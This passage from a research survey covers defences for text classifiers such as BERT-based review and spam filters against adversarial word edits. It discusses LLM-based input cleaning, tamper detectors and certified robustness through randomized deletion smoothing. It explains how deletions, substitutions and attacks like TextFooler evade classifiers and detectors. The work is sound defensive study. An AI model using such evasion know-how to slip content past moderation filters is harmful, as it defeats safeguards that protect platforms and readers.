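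In *ExplainableGuard*, Guan, Zhai and colleagues (2025) used the reasoning model DeepSeek-Reasoner to clean each text and explain its changes. On full-length film reviews, attack success fell only from 38.7% to 30.1%. The model also changed these reviews more than shorter texts. On a measure of shared words and word pairs, where 1 means identical, the cleaned reviews scored 0.62 against their originals, while the shorter texts scored 0.81 or more. Guan and colleagues don't report how accurately the classifier handled cleaned versions of texts that hadn't been attacked, so the effect on honest writers is unknown.

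Chai and colleagues got better results on short posts about news events. Cleaning the posts with a language model reduced the success rates of four attacks on BERT from 44–75% to 19–35%, close to what they achieved by averaging BERT's scores over several rephrased copies.

Rewriting can be the wrong choice for detecting fake reviews, because the filter may depend on style. *Attacking Only Half the Data* (2026) tested paraphrasing as a defence for a detector of machine-written text. Averaging over five paraphrases of each document lowered the detector's AUC from 0.95 to 0.81 on untouched text, and from 0.96 to 0.77 on attacked text. The paraphraser had replaced both the human and the machine authors' styles with its own. A fake-review filter that relies on similar clues would probably become less reliable for the same reason.

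### Why deletions resist repair

A program that cleans text before it is classified can detect a misspelling such as "frendly" because it is not a word, and has few corrections to choose from because few words resemble it. When a word is deleted, the remaining text may neither show that something is missing nor narrow down what it was.

Suppose a customer writes "The staff were not friendly" and an edit removes "not". The cleaner receives "The staff were friendly", which a satisfied customer could also have written. If the cleaner has only this sentence as input, it must either leave both customers' reviews unchanged or insert "not" into both. If 10,000 reviews consist of this sentence and 10 of them have lost a "not", inserting it everywhere would repair 10 reviews and falsify 9,990. A more capable language model can't do better, because the missing information is not in its input.

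Lin and colleagues had the same problem in reverse. Their cleaner failed to remove a "not" that an attack had inserted into a sentence, because the result looked like natural text.

Broken grammar sometimes shows that a word is missing but not which word. "The staff were." could have ended in "rude" or "lovely". Correcting the grammar can even make matters worse. Samanta and Mehta's attack turned "an interesting 2 hours" into "an 2 hours", and a grammar corrector might delete "an", which would remove the sign of tampering without restoring the praise.

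The rest of the review can narrow the choice. If "The staff were friendly" comes just before "They ignored us for half an hour and laughed when we complained", it may well have lost a "not", or it may be sarcasm. But when the context is strong enough to justify a repair, a good classifier should usually reach the right verdict without one. If nothing else in the review expresses dissatisfaction, the edited text really is praise, so labelling it positive is not a mistake that a cleaner needs to prevent.

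A cleaner that changes words too readily can reverse a reviewer's opinion. One film review in Guan and colleagues' tests called the film touching, complained about the ending and closed with "except for that, I hate the movie". The cleaner changed "hate" to "love" because "hate" didn't fit the rest of the review. Guan and colleagues count this as a success, and the words "except for that" make the change reasonable. But people do write clumsy or contradictory reviews, and if a customer really hated the film, the same change would reverse their verdict. Even if the platform published the original review and used the cleaned copy only for classification, the classifier would still count the complaint as praise.

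### Flagging tampered text

A platform can also leave the text as it is and use a *tamper detector* to flag it for a human check. Rusert (2025), in *RedHerring Attack*, tested three detectors that work in different ways:

- WDR removes each word in turn and records how the classifier's scores change. Removing a word that an attacker planted tends to weaken the current verdict, and a second model learns to recognise the pattern.
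- FGWS applies frequency-guided word substitution and flags the text if the probability of the current verdict drops by more than five percentage points.
- UAPAD adds a fixed disturbance to the input and flags the text if the verdict changes, because attacked texts often lie close to the decision threshold.

On an even mix of untouched IMDB film reviews and reviews attacked with PWWS, the detectors were right 70% to 91% of the time. On single sentences from film reviews, they were right 56% to 84% of the time. Rusert also showed that deliberate edits can mislead the detectors themselves.

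PWWS replaces words, so these figures don't show how well the detectors would catch deletions. WDR and FGWS both rely on a suspicious word being present, and a deletion doesn't add one. UAPAD might do better, because an attacker usually stops deleting as soon as the verdict changes, which tends to leave the score near the threshold. But honest reviews that mix praise and criticism also score near the threshold, and UAPAD would probably flag them as well.

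### False alarms

Rusert's results imply that the detectors wrongly flagged between 8% and 31% of the untouched IMDB reviews, depending on the detector and the classifier. Even the lower end of that range is a problem when tampering is rare. Suppose 100 of 10,000 reviews have been altered, and a detector catches 90% of them but also flags 10% of the rest. It flags 90 altered reviews and 990 unaltered ones, so eleven out of twelve flags are false.

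These errors probably affect some writers more than others. FGWS treats a word as suspicious if it was rare in the training data, as dialect words and local names often are. A search for missing words would also mistake some normal omissions for an attacker's deletions, because people writing in a second language often leave out articles, and some dialects of English omit "are" in sentences such as "They friendly". None of the studies of cleaners and detectors described here measured false alarms separately for dialect or second-language writing, so the size of the effect is unknown.

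A related problem arises when software labels typing errors as deliberate. Guan and colleagues' cleaner correctly changed "gaol" to "goal" in a question about New Year's resolutions, but its explanation described the error as intentional and probably meant to get past keyword filters. Although an attack did produce the error in this experiment, anyone typing quickly could make the same one. A platform that punished users based on such explanations would punish some who had only mistyped a word.

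Correcting an ordinary typing error does little harm if the correction is right, but flagging it as tampering can delay or block an honest review. This is a reason to correct spelling routinely but require stronger evidence before flagging a text.

### The cost per text

Table lookups and small spelling correctors add little processing time to classification. Gupta and colleagues measured an average of 95 milliseconds per text with their rewriter, compared with 22 for a defence that retrains the classifier. For a site that receives a million reviews a day, the rewriter would need about 26 hours of processing a day on one machine like theirs, and the retrained classifier about 6.

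The computation that detectors need varies just as much. FGWS and UAPAD run the classifier only twice per text, but WDR runs it once for every word and once for the full text, which means 216 runs for a 215-word review. Guan and colleagues consider their reasoning model too slow for busy services that need an immediate answer, and suggest using it for smaller numbers of important texts or for analysis afterwards.

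## Guarantees that a limited number of edits cannot change the verdict

Researchers tested the defences described so far by attacking them, so a better attack might still succeed. Huang, Marchant and colleagues (2023) recall in *RS-Del* that attackers broke six of nine defences accepted at a large 2018 machine learning conference before the conference took place.

A *certificate* is a mathematical guarantee that no edit up to a stated size can change the classifier's verdict on a particular text. It holds even against an attacker who knows everything about the classifier and has unlimited computing power. The size is an *edit distance*, the smallest number of word deletions, insertions and replacements that turns one text into another. The largest distance the guarantee covers is the text's *certified radius*.

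For a linear model, adding up the largest word contributions is enough to guarantee that a limited number of deletions cannot change the verdict. No such simple calculation works for neural networks, and testing every edited text is impractical. With a vocabulary of 50,000 words, one edit can turn a 200-word review into about 20 million different texts, and two edits can produce about 200 trillion. Some methods go through a network layer by layer to calculate limits on its output, but they only work for small networks.

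### Voting over randomly shortened copies

*Randomized smoothing* avoids the problem by building a new classifier that is easier to analyse. This classifier makes many randomly altered copies of a text, runs an ordinary classifier on each, and returns the majority verdict. *RS-Del* creates each copy by deleting words independently, each with the same probability p.

With p = 0.9, each copy of a 200-word review keeps about 20 words. Any one word appears in only 10% of the copies, so an attacker who removes or changes it can affect only those votes. Developers also train the underlying classifier on randomly shortened texts so that it can classify these fragments.

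For text, the procedure typically runs as follows:

1. Make 1,000 shortened copies, classify them, and take the most common label as the verdict.
2. Make 4,000 new copies and count how many get that label.
3. From this count, calculate a lower limit on the label's true share of all possible copies, with 95% confidence.
4. Calculate the certified radius from that limit, or give no verdict if the limit is too low.

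The second batch is necessary because a label may have won the first batch by luck, and reusing that batch would make the label look stronger than it is. Even if all 4,000 copies agree, the lower limit is only 99.92%. An unlucky sample can also make the calculated radius too large, but the chance of this is at most 5%.

### How many deletions the vote survives

A classifier gives each copy of a review one of two labels, and m is the share of copies that get the winning label. An attacker then deletes r words from the review.

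Each word disappears with probability p, so a share p^r of the copies of the original review lack all r of those words. The other words disappear at random in these copies just as they do in copies of the attacker's shortened review, so the winning label is equally common in both groups.

Among all copies of the original, only a share 1 − m got the losing label. In the worst case, every one of them lacks the r words. They then make up (1 − m) / p^r of that group, so after the attack the winning label still has a share of at least

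1 − (1 − m) / p^r.

One defense classifies many copies of a text, each with words deleted at random, and takes the majority verdict. Suppose each word is deleted independently with probability p, and the winning verdict's share of the copies is m. If an attacker deletes r words from the original text, that share is still at least 1 − (1 − m)/p^r, and the verdict holds while this bound exceeds one half. With p = 0.9 and m = 0.99, the bound is 97.1% after 10 deletions, 50.7% after 37 and 45.2% after 38, so the certificate covers up to 37 deletions.

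### Why only six edits when the attacker can add words

If the attacker inserts r words instead, a share 1 − p^r of the edited review's copies contain at least one of them. Votes on the original don't show how the classifier labels those copies, so in the worst case all of them vote against the original verdict. The remaining copies match copies of the original, so the winning share is at least m × p^r. In the same example, this minimum is 52.6% after six insertions and 47.3% after seven.

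A replacement takes a known word away and also adds an unknown one. The winning share is then at least

p^r − (1 − m),

or 52.1% after six replacements and 46.8% after seven. Huang and colleagues prove that this formula also covers every mixture of r edits, so the certified radius for edits of any kind is six.

The gap between 37 and six thus comes from new words, which were not in any of the copies the classifier voted on. Deleting words creates no new copies, since every copy of the shortened review was already a possible copy of the original. One new word can appear in 10% of the copies, and at least one of seven new words can appear in more than half.

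This also limits the radius for edits of any kind. Even if every copy of the original gets the same label, the certificate covers at most 6 edits when p is 0.9, 13 when it is 0.95 and 68 when it is 0.99. A developer has to delete more of each text to get a larger radius.

It also matters which text the calculation starts from. The 37 deletions count from an original review with a 99% share. A platform usually receives a review after any tampering. If the received review has a 99% share, the platform might ask whether the complete original would have got the same verdict. The missing words are then unknown words, and the limit is six again. (The summary table in *RS-Del* likewise counts edits from the altered text back to the original, so its entry for insertions gives the limit on an attacker's deletions.)

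### Protecting the verdict that attackers want to change

Because abusive posters want false negatives, a filter can protect "harmless" verdicts less in order to protect "abusive" ones more. If it flags a post when the classifier labels more than 10% of the copies abusive, then for an abusive post with a 99% share and p = 0.9, the radius rises from six edits to 20, and the limit for deletions alone rises from 37 to 42. But the filter would also flag a harmless post if the classifier misjudged just over 10% of its copies.

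Huang and colleagues tested such thresholds on malicious software, treating each byte of a program file as a word. With 99.5% of the bytes deleted, the smoothed classifier labelled 96.5% of the files correctly, compared with 98.9% for an ordinary classifier. The median radius was 137 bytes, and changing the threshold raised the median for malicious files to as much as 582 bytes without lowering accuracy. But a file has far more bytes than a review has words, so plenty remain for the classifier to use even after 99.5% are deleted.

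### Reviews and spam

Huang, Marchant and colleagues (2024) applied the method to text in *CERT-ED* and extended it to more than two labels. With star ratings, for example, the winner may have well under half of the votes, so the proof uses its lead over the runner-up. After r edits, up to a fraction 1 − p^r of the copies can switch from the winner to the runner-up, which shrinks the lead by twice that amount. If four stars gets 60% of the votes and three stars gets 25%, the lead is 35 points. With p = 0.9, one edit can reduce it by up to 20 points and two edits by up to 38, so the radius is one.

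The table shows how the deletion rate affected results on IMDB film reviews and on spam and legitimate emails. The reviews and emails both average about 230 words. The ceiling is the largest radius a unanimous vote could give.

| Deletion rate | Ceiling | Film reviews: accuracy, median radius | Emails: accuracy, median radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| No smoothing | – | 93.5%, – | 98.0%, – |
| 70% | 1 | 93.0%, 1 | 98.2%, 1 |
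| 80% | 3 | 89.6%, 1 | 97.8%, 3 |
| 90% | 6 | 88.3%, 2 | 97.8%, 6 |
| 95% | 13 | 85.6%, 3 | 97.8%, 10 |
| 99% | 68 | 68.0%, 6 | 84.2%, 25 |

Emails could lose 95% of their words with almost no effect on accuracy, and at deletion rates up to 90% the median email reached the ceiling. Film reviews did much worse. Huang and colleagues suggest this is because sentiment can depend on a single adjective or on whether "not" is present. At a 90% deletion rate, any given "not" is missing from nine out of ten copies.

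These radii cover edits of any kind, so they understate the protection against deletion alone. At a 90% deletion rate, a radius of two implies that roughly 69% to 77% of a film review's copies got the winning label. By the deletion formula, that share guarantees the verdict against four to seven deletions. For the median review, the guarantee would still not cover an attacker who can delete ten well-chosen words.

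### Deleting more from longer texts

A 90% deletion rate leaves 100 words of a 1,000-word review but only five words of a 50-word one. Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues (2025), in *AdaptDel*, therefore let the rate rise with length:

deletion rate = the larger of 0.9 and 1 − k / (number of words).

With k set to 23 for film reviews, each copy of a long review keeps about 23 words on average. The deletion rate is 95.4% for a 500-word review and 90% for reviews of up to 230 words.

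The proof is harder because adding or removing words also changes the deletion rate, so a copy of a given length may be more likely to come from the edited review than from the original. The calculation assumes that the winning votes fall on the copies where they help least after the edit, and it tries every combination of deletions, insertions and replacements that adds up to r. The result depends only on the lengths of the texts and the number of words they share, so the software does not have to examine each edited text.

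A second version, AdaptDel+, groups texts by length and searches for the best deletion rate for each group. The table compares both versions with CERT-ED and with RanMASK, an earlier method that replaces words with a placeholder instead of deleting them. Each cell gives accuracy on unedited texts and the mean certified radius, where misclassified texts count as having a radius of zero.

| Method | Yelp reviews, five ratings | IMDB film reviews | Emails |
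|---|---|---|---|
| No smoothing | 69.25%, – | 93.48%, – | 98.02%, – |
| RanMASK (replacements only) | 57.15%, 0.61 | 86.87%, 2.33 | 97.65%, 5.09 |
| CERT-ED | 58.57%, 0.75 | 88.26%, 2.35 | 97.81%, 5.03 |
| AdaptDel | 56.98%, 0.99 | 87.99%, 2.86 | 97.73%, 6.25 |
| AdaptDel+ | 56.22%, 0.77 | 88.06%, 2.77 | 96.93%, 12.35 |

AdaptDel raises the number of mistakes per 1,000 film reviews from 65 to 120, and its guarantee covers about three edits in a review of 231 words. The extra mistakes are hard to justify if few reviews have been tampered with. The results are worse on Yelp, where accuracy falls by 12 percentage points and the average guarantee covers just under one edit. Yelp reviews are shorter, and a verdict changes more easily when there are five possible ratings. At least half of the Yelp reviews had no guarantee, because the classifier either got them wrong or chose a rating by too small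 a margin. On spam email, AdaptDel loses almost no accuracy and its guarantee covers six edits.

### What "30 orders of magnitude" means

*AdaptDel* reports an improvement of up to 30 orders of magnitude over earlier certificates, measured by the number of different texts a guarantee covers, not the number of words an attacker may change. For the median email, CERT-ED covered about 10^39 texts and AdaptDel+ about 10^73. With a vocabulary of about 50,000 words, each additional edit multiplies the number of possible texts by several million, so this increase corresponds to only about five more edits.

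Much of AdaptDel's advantage over CERT-ED also comes from deleting more words. The comparison fixed CERT-ED's deletion rate at 90%. In the 2024 tests, CERT-ED with a 95% rate covered about 10^67 texts for the median email, and its accuracy of 97.8% was slightly better than that of AdaptDel+. For the median film review, CERT-ED and both versions of AdaptDel covered between 10^14 and 10^15 texts, so adapting the rate made hardly any difference there.

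### The cost, and how the method fares under attack

Certifying a text takes 5,000 runs of the underlying classifier, 1,000 for the verdict and 4,000 for the radius. On an A100 graphics processor, this took an average of 2.9 seconds per IMDB review with AdaptDel and 13.3 seconds with RanMASK, whose copies stay as long as the original. A site that receives a million such reviews a day would need about 34 of these processors running continuously to certify them all with AdaptDel.

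A platform doesn't have to calculate the radius for every review. The vote resists edits even without that calculation, so 1,000 runs or fewer may be enough for routine filtering. With fewer runs, the result of a close vote may depend on chance.

Huang and colleagues also attacked the smoothed classifiers without limiting the attacks to the certified radius. They used 100 copies per verdict and 200 texts from each collection. On film reviews, TextFooler reduced AdaptDel's accuracy from 86% to 48.5%, and that of a classifier trained on shifted word vectors from 94% to 10%. AdaptDel did worse than the other classifier against CLARE, which can insert words as well as replace them, with an accuracy of 66.5% compared with 73.5%. On email, AdaptDel's accuracy after TextFooler was 94%, compared with 51% for the other classifier.

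Smoothing therefore seems to help beyond the guaranteed radius, especially against word replacement. But each attack had to stop after 3,000 queries or two hours, and attacks that ran out of time counted as failures. None of the five attacks tested worked by deletion alone.

### Which edits other certificates cover

Certificates for text differ in the edits they cover, so their radii are not directly comparable. Like RanMASK, *Text-CRS* (Zhang, Hong and colleagues, 2023) and *CluCERT* (Wang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) build on randomized smoothing. *Text-CRS* randomly changes the words' order and embeddings. *CluCERT* replaces random words with synonyms and uses a large language model to classify the results.

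| Method | Edits covered |
|---|---|
| RS-Del, CERT-ED, AdaptDel | Any mixture of deletions, insertions and replacements |
| RanMASK | Replacements |
| Text-CRS | Synonym replacement, reordering, insertion and deletion, with limits on how far words move or how much their embeddings change |
| CluCERT | Replacements in a shortened version of the text, under an extra assumption |

RanMASK compares texts position by position. If someone deletes the first word of a review, every later word moves up one place, so nearly every position holds a different word. A single deletion can therefore exceed a guarantee that covers several replacements. Masking keeps the remaining words in place, which probably helps with short texts. On news items averaging 38 words, RanMASK was slightly more accurate than CERT-ED at high deletion rates. On film reviews with 95% of the words masked, however, its accuracy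 fell to 50%, no better than guessing, while CERT-ED still reached 85.6% with 95% of the words deleted.

*Text-CRS* appears to cover the widest range of edits, but Huang and colleagues argue that its certificate for deletion rarely covers an arbitrary deletion. The certificate holds only if the total distance that words move stays within a limit. Suppose a 200-word review fills the classifier's whole input. Deleting the first word moves the other 199 words forward one place each, and the blank it leaves moves 199 places to the end. The total is 398, but the certificate allows at most 200 even if the vote is unanimous. By the same calculation, the certificate cannot cover deleting the first word of any text that fills the input and has more than two words. Deleting a word near the end moves fewer words and may still be covered, as may deletions in a short text followed by many blanks. *Text-CRS*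 reports an average certified accuracy of 81.7% across several attacks, but that figure uses the paper's own definition of a covered edit.

*CluCERT* uses a language model to pick out the most important words and discards the rest. It then makes variants with synonyms, groups them by meaning, and counts votes only from the largest group. On single sentences from film reviews, this gave an average radius of 1.58 replacements, compared with 1.24 for RanMASK. The radius applies to the shortened text, so it doesn't directly measure how many words someone can change in the full review. An edit to the full review might also change which words the language model keeps.

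The guarantee also depends on a doubtful assumption. Its proof uses the rate at which the verdict changes when a copy contains one of the attacker's words. Wang and colleagues estimate this rate from votes on the unedited text, assuming that the classifier's verdict on a copy is roughly independent of whether the copy contains those words. But attackers choose words because the verdict depends on them, so the assumption is weakest for the words they are most likely to edit.

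### When a guaranteed verdict is wrong

A certificate guarantees that a limited number of edits can't change the verdict, but the verdict may still be wrong. If a smoothed classifier labels 95% of the copies of a sarcastic complaint as praise, edits within the certified radius won't change that wrong verdict. Researchers know the correct labels in their test collections, so they can give misclassified reviews a radius of zero. A platform doesn't know the correct label of a new review, so a large radius gives it little reason to trust the verdict.

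Some edits within the radius change the correct label. Huang and colleagues give the example of replacing "likes" with "hates" in a sentence that says someone likes cats. This takes one edit, so a classifier certified for a radius of one at that sentence must give both versions the same label. Deleting "not" from "The staff were not friendly" causes the same problem if the review contains no other opinion, and a larger radius makes such errors more common. The guarantee is more useful when a review expresses its opinion in several places, because a few edits are less likely to change its overall meaning.

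The conflict is clearest in very short texts. With a 90% deletion rate, a six-word text loses all its words in 53% of its copies. The classifier gives every blank copy the same label, so that label gets most of the votes whatever the six words were. "Terrible value" and "Excellent value" would get the same verdict, and no deletion could change it. AdaptDel's basic version has the same weakness in these tests because its deletion rate never falls below 90%.

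A guarantee based on the number of edits also works better against some attackers than others. A misspelled word counts as one replacement, so the guarantee holds when someone disguises two or three words in a post that the filter would otherwise catch by a large majority. But a paid reviewer can write a new review, and the certificate for the first draft doesn't apply to a second one that differs by 50 words.
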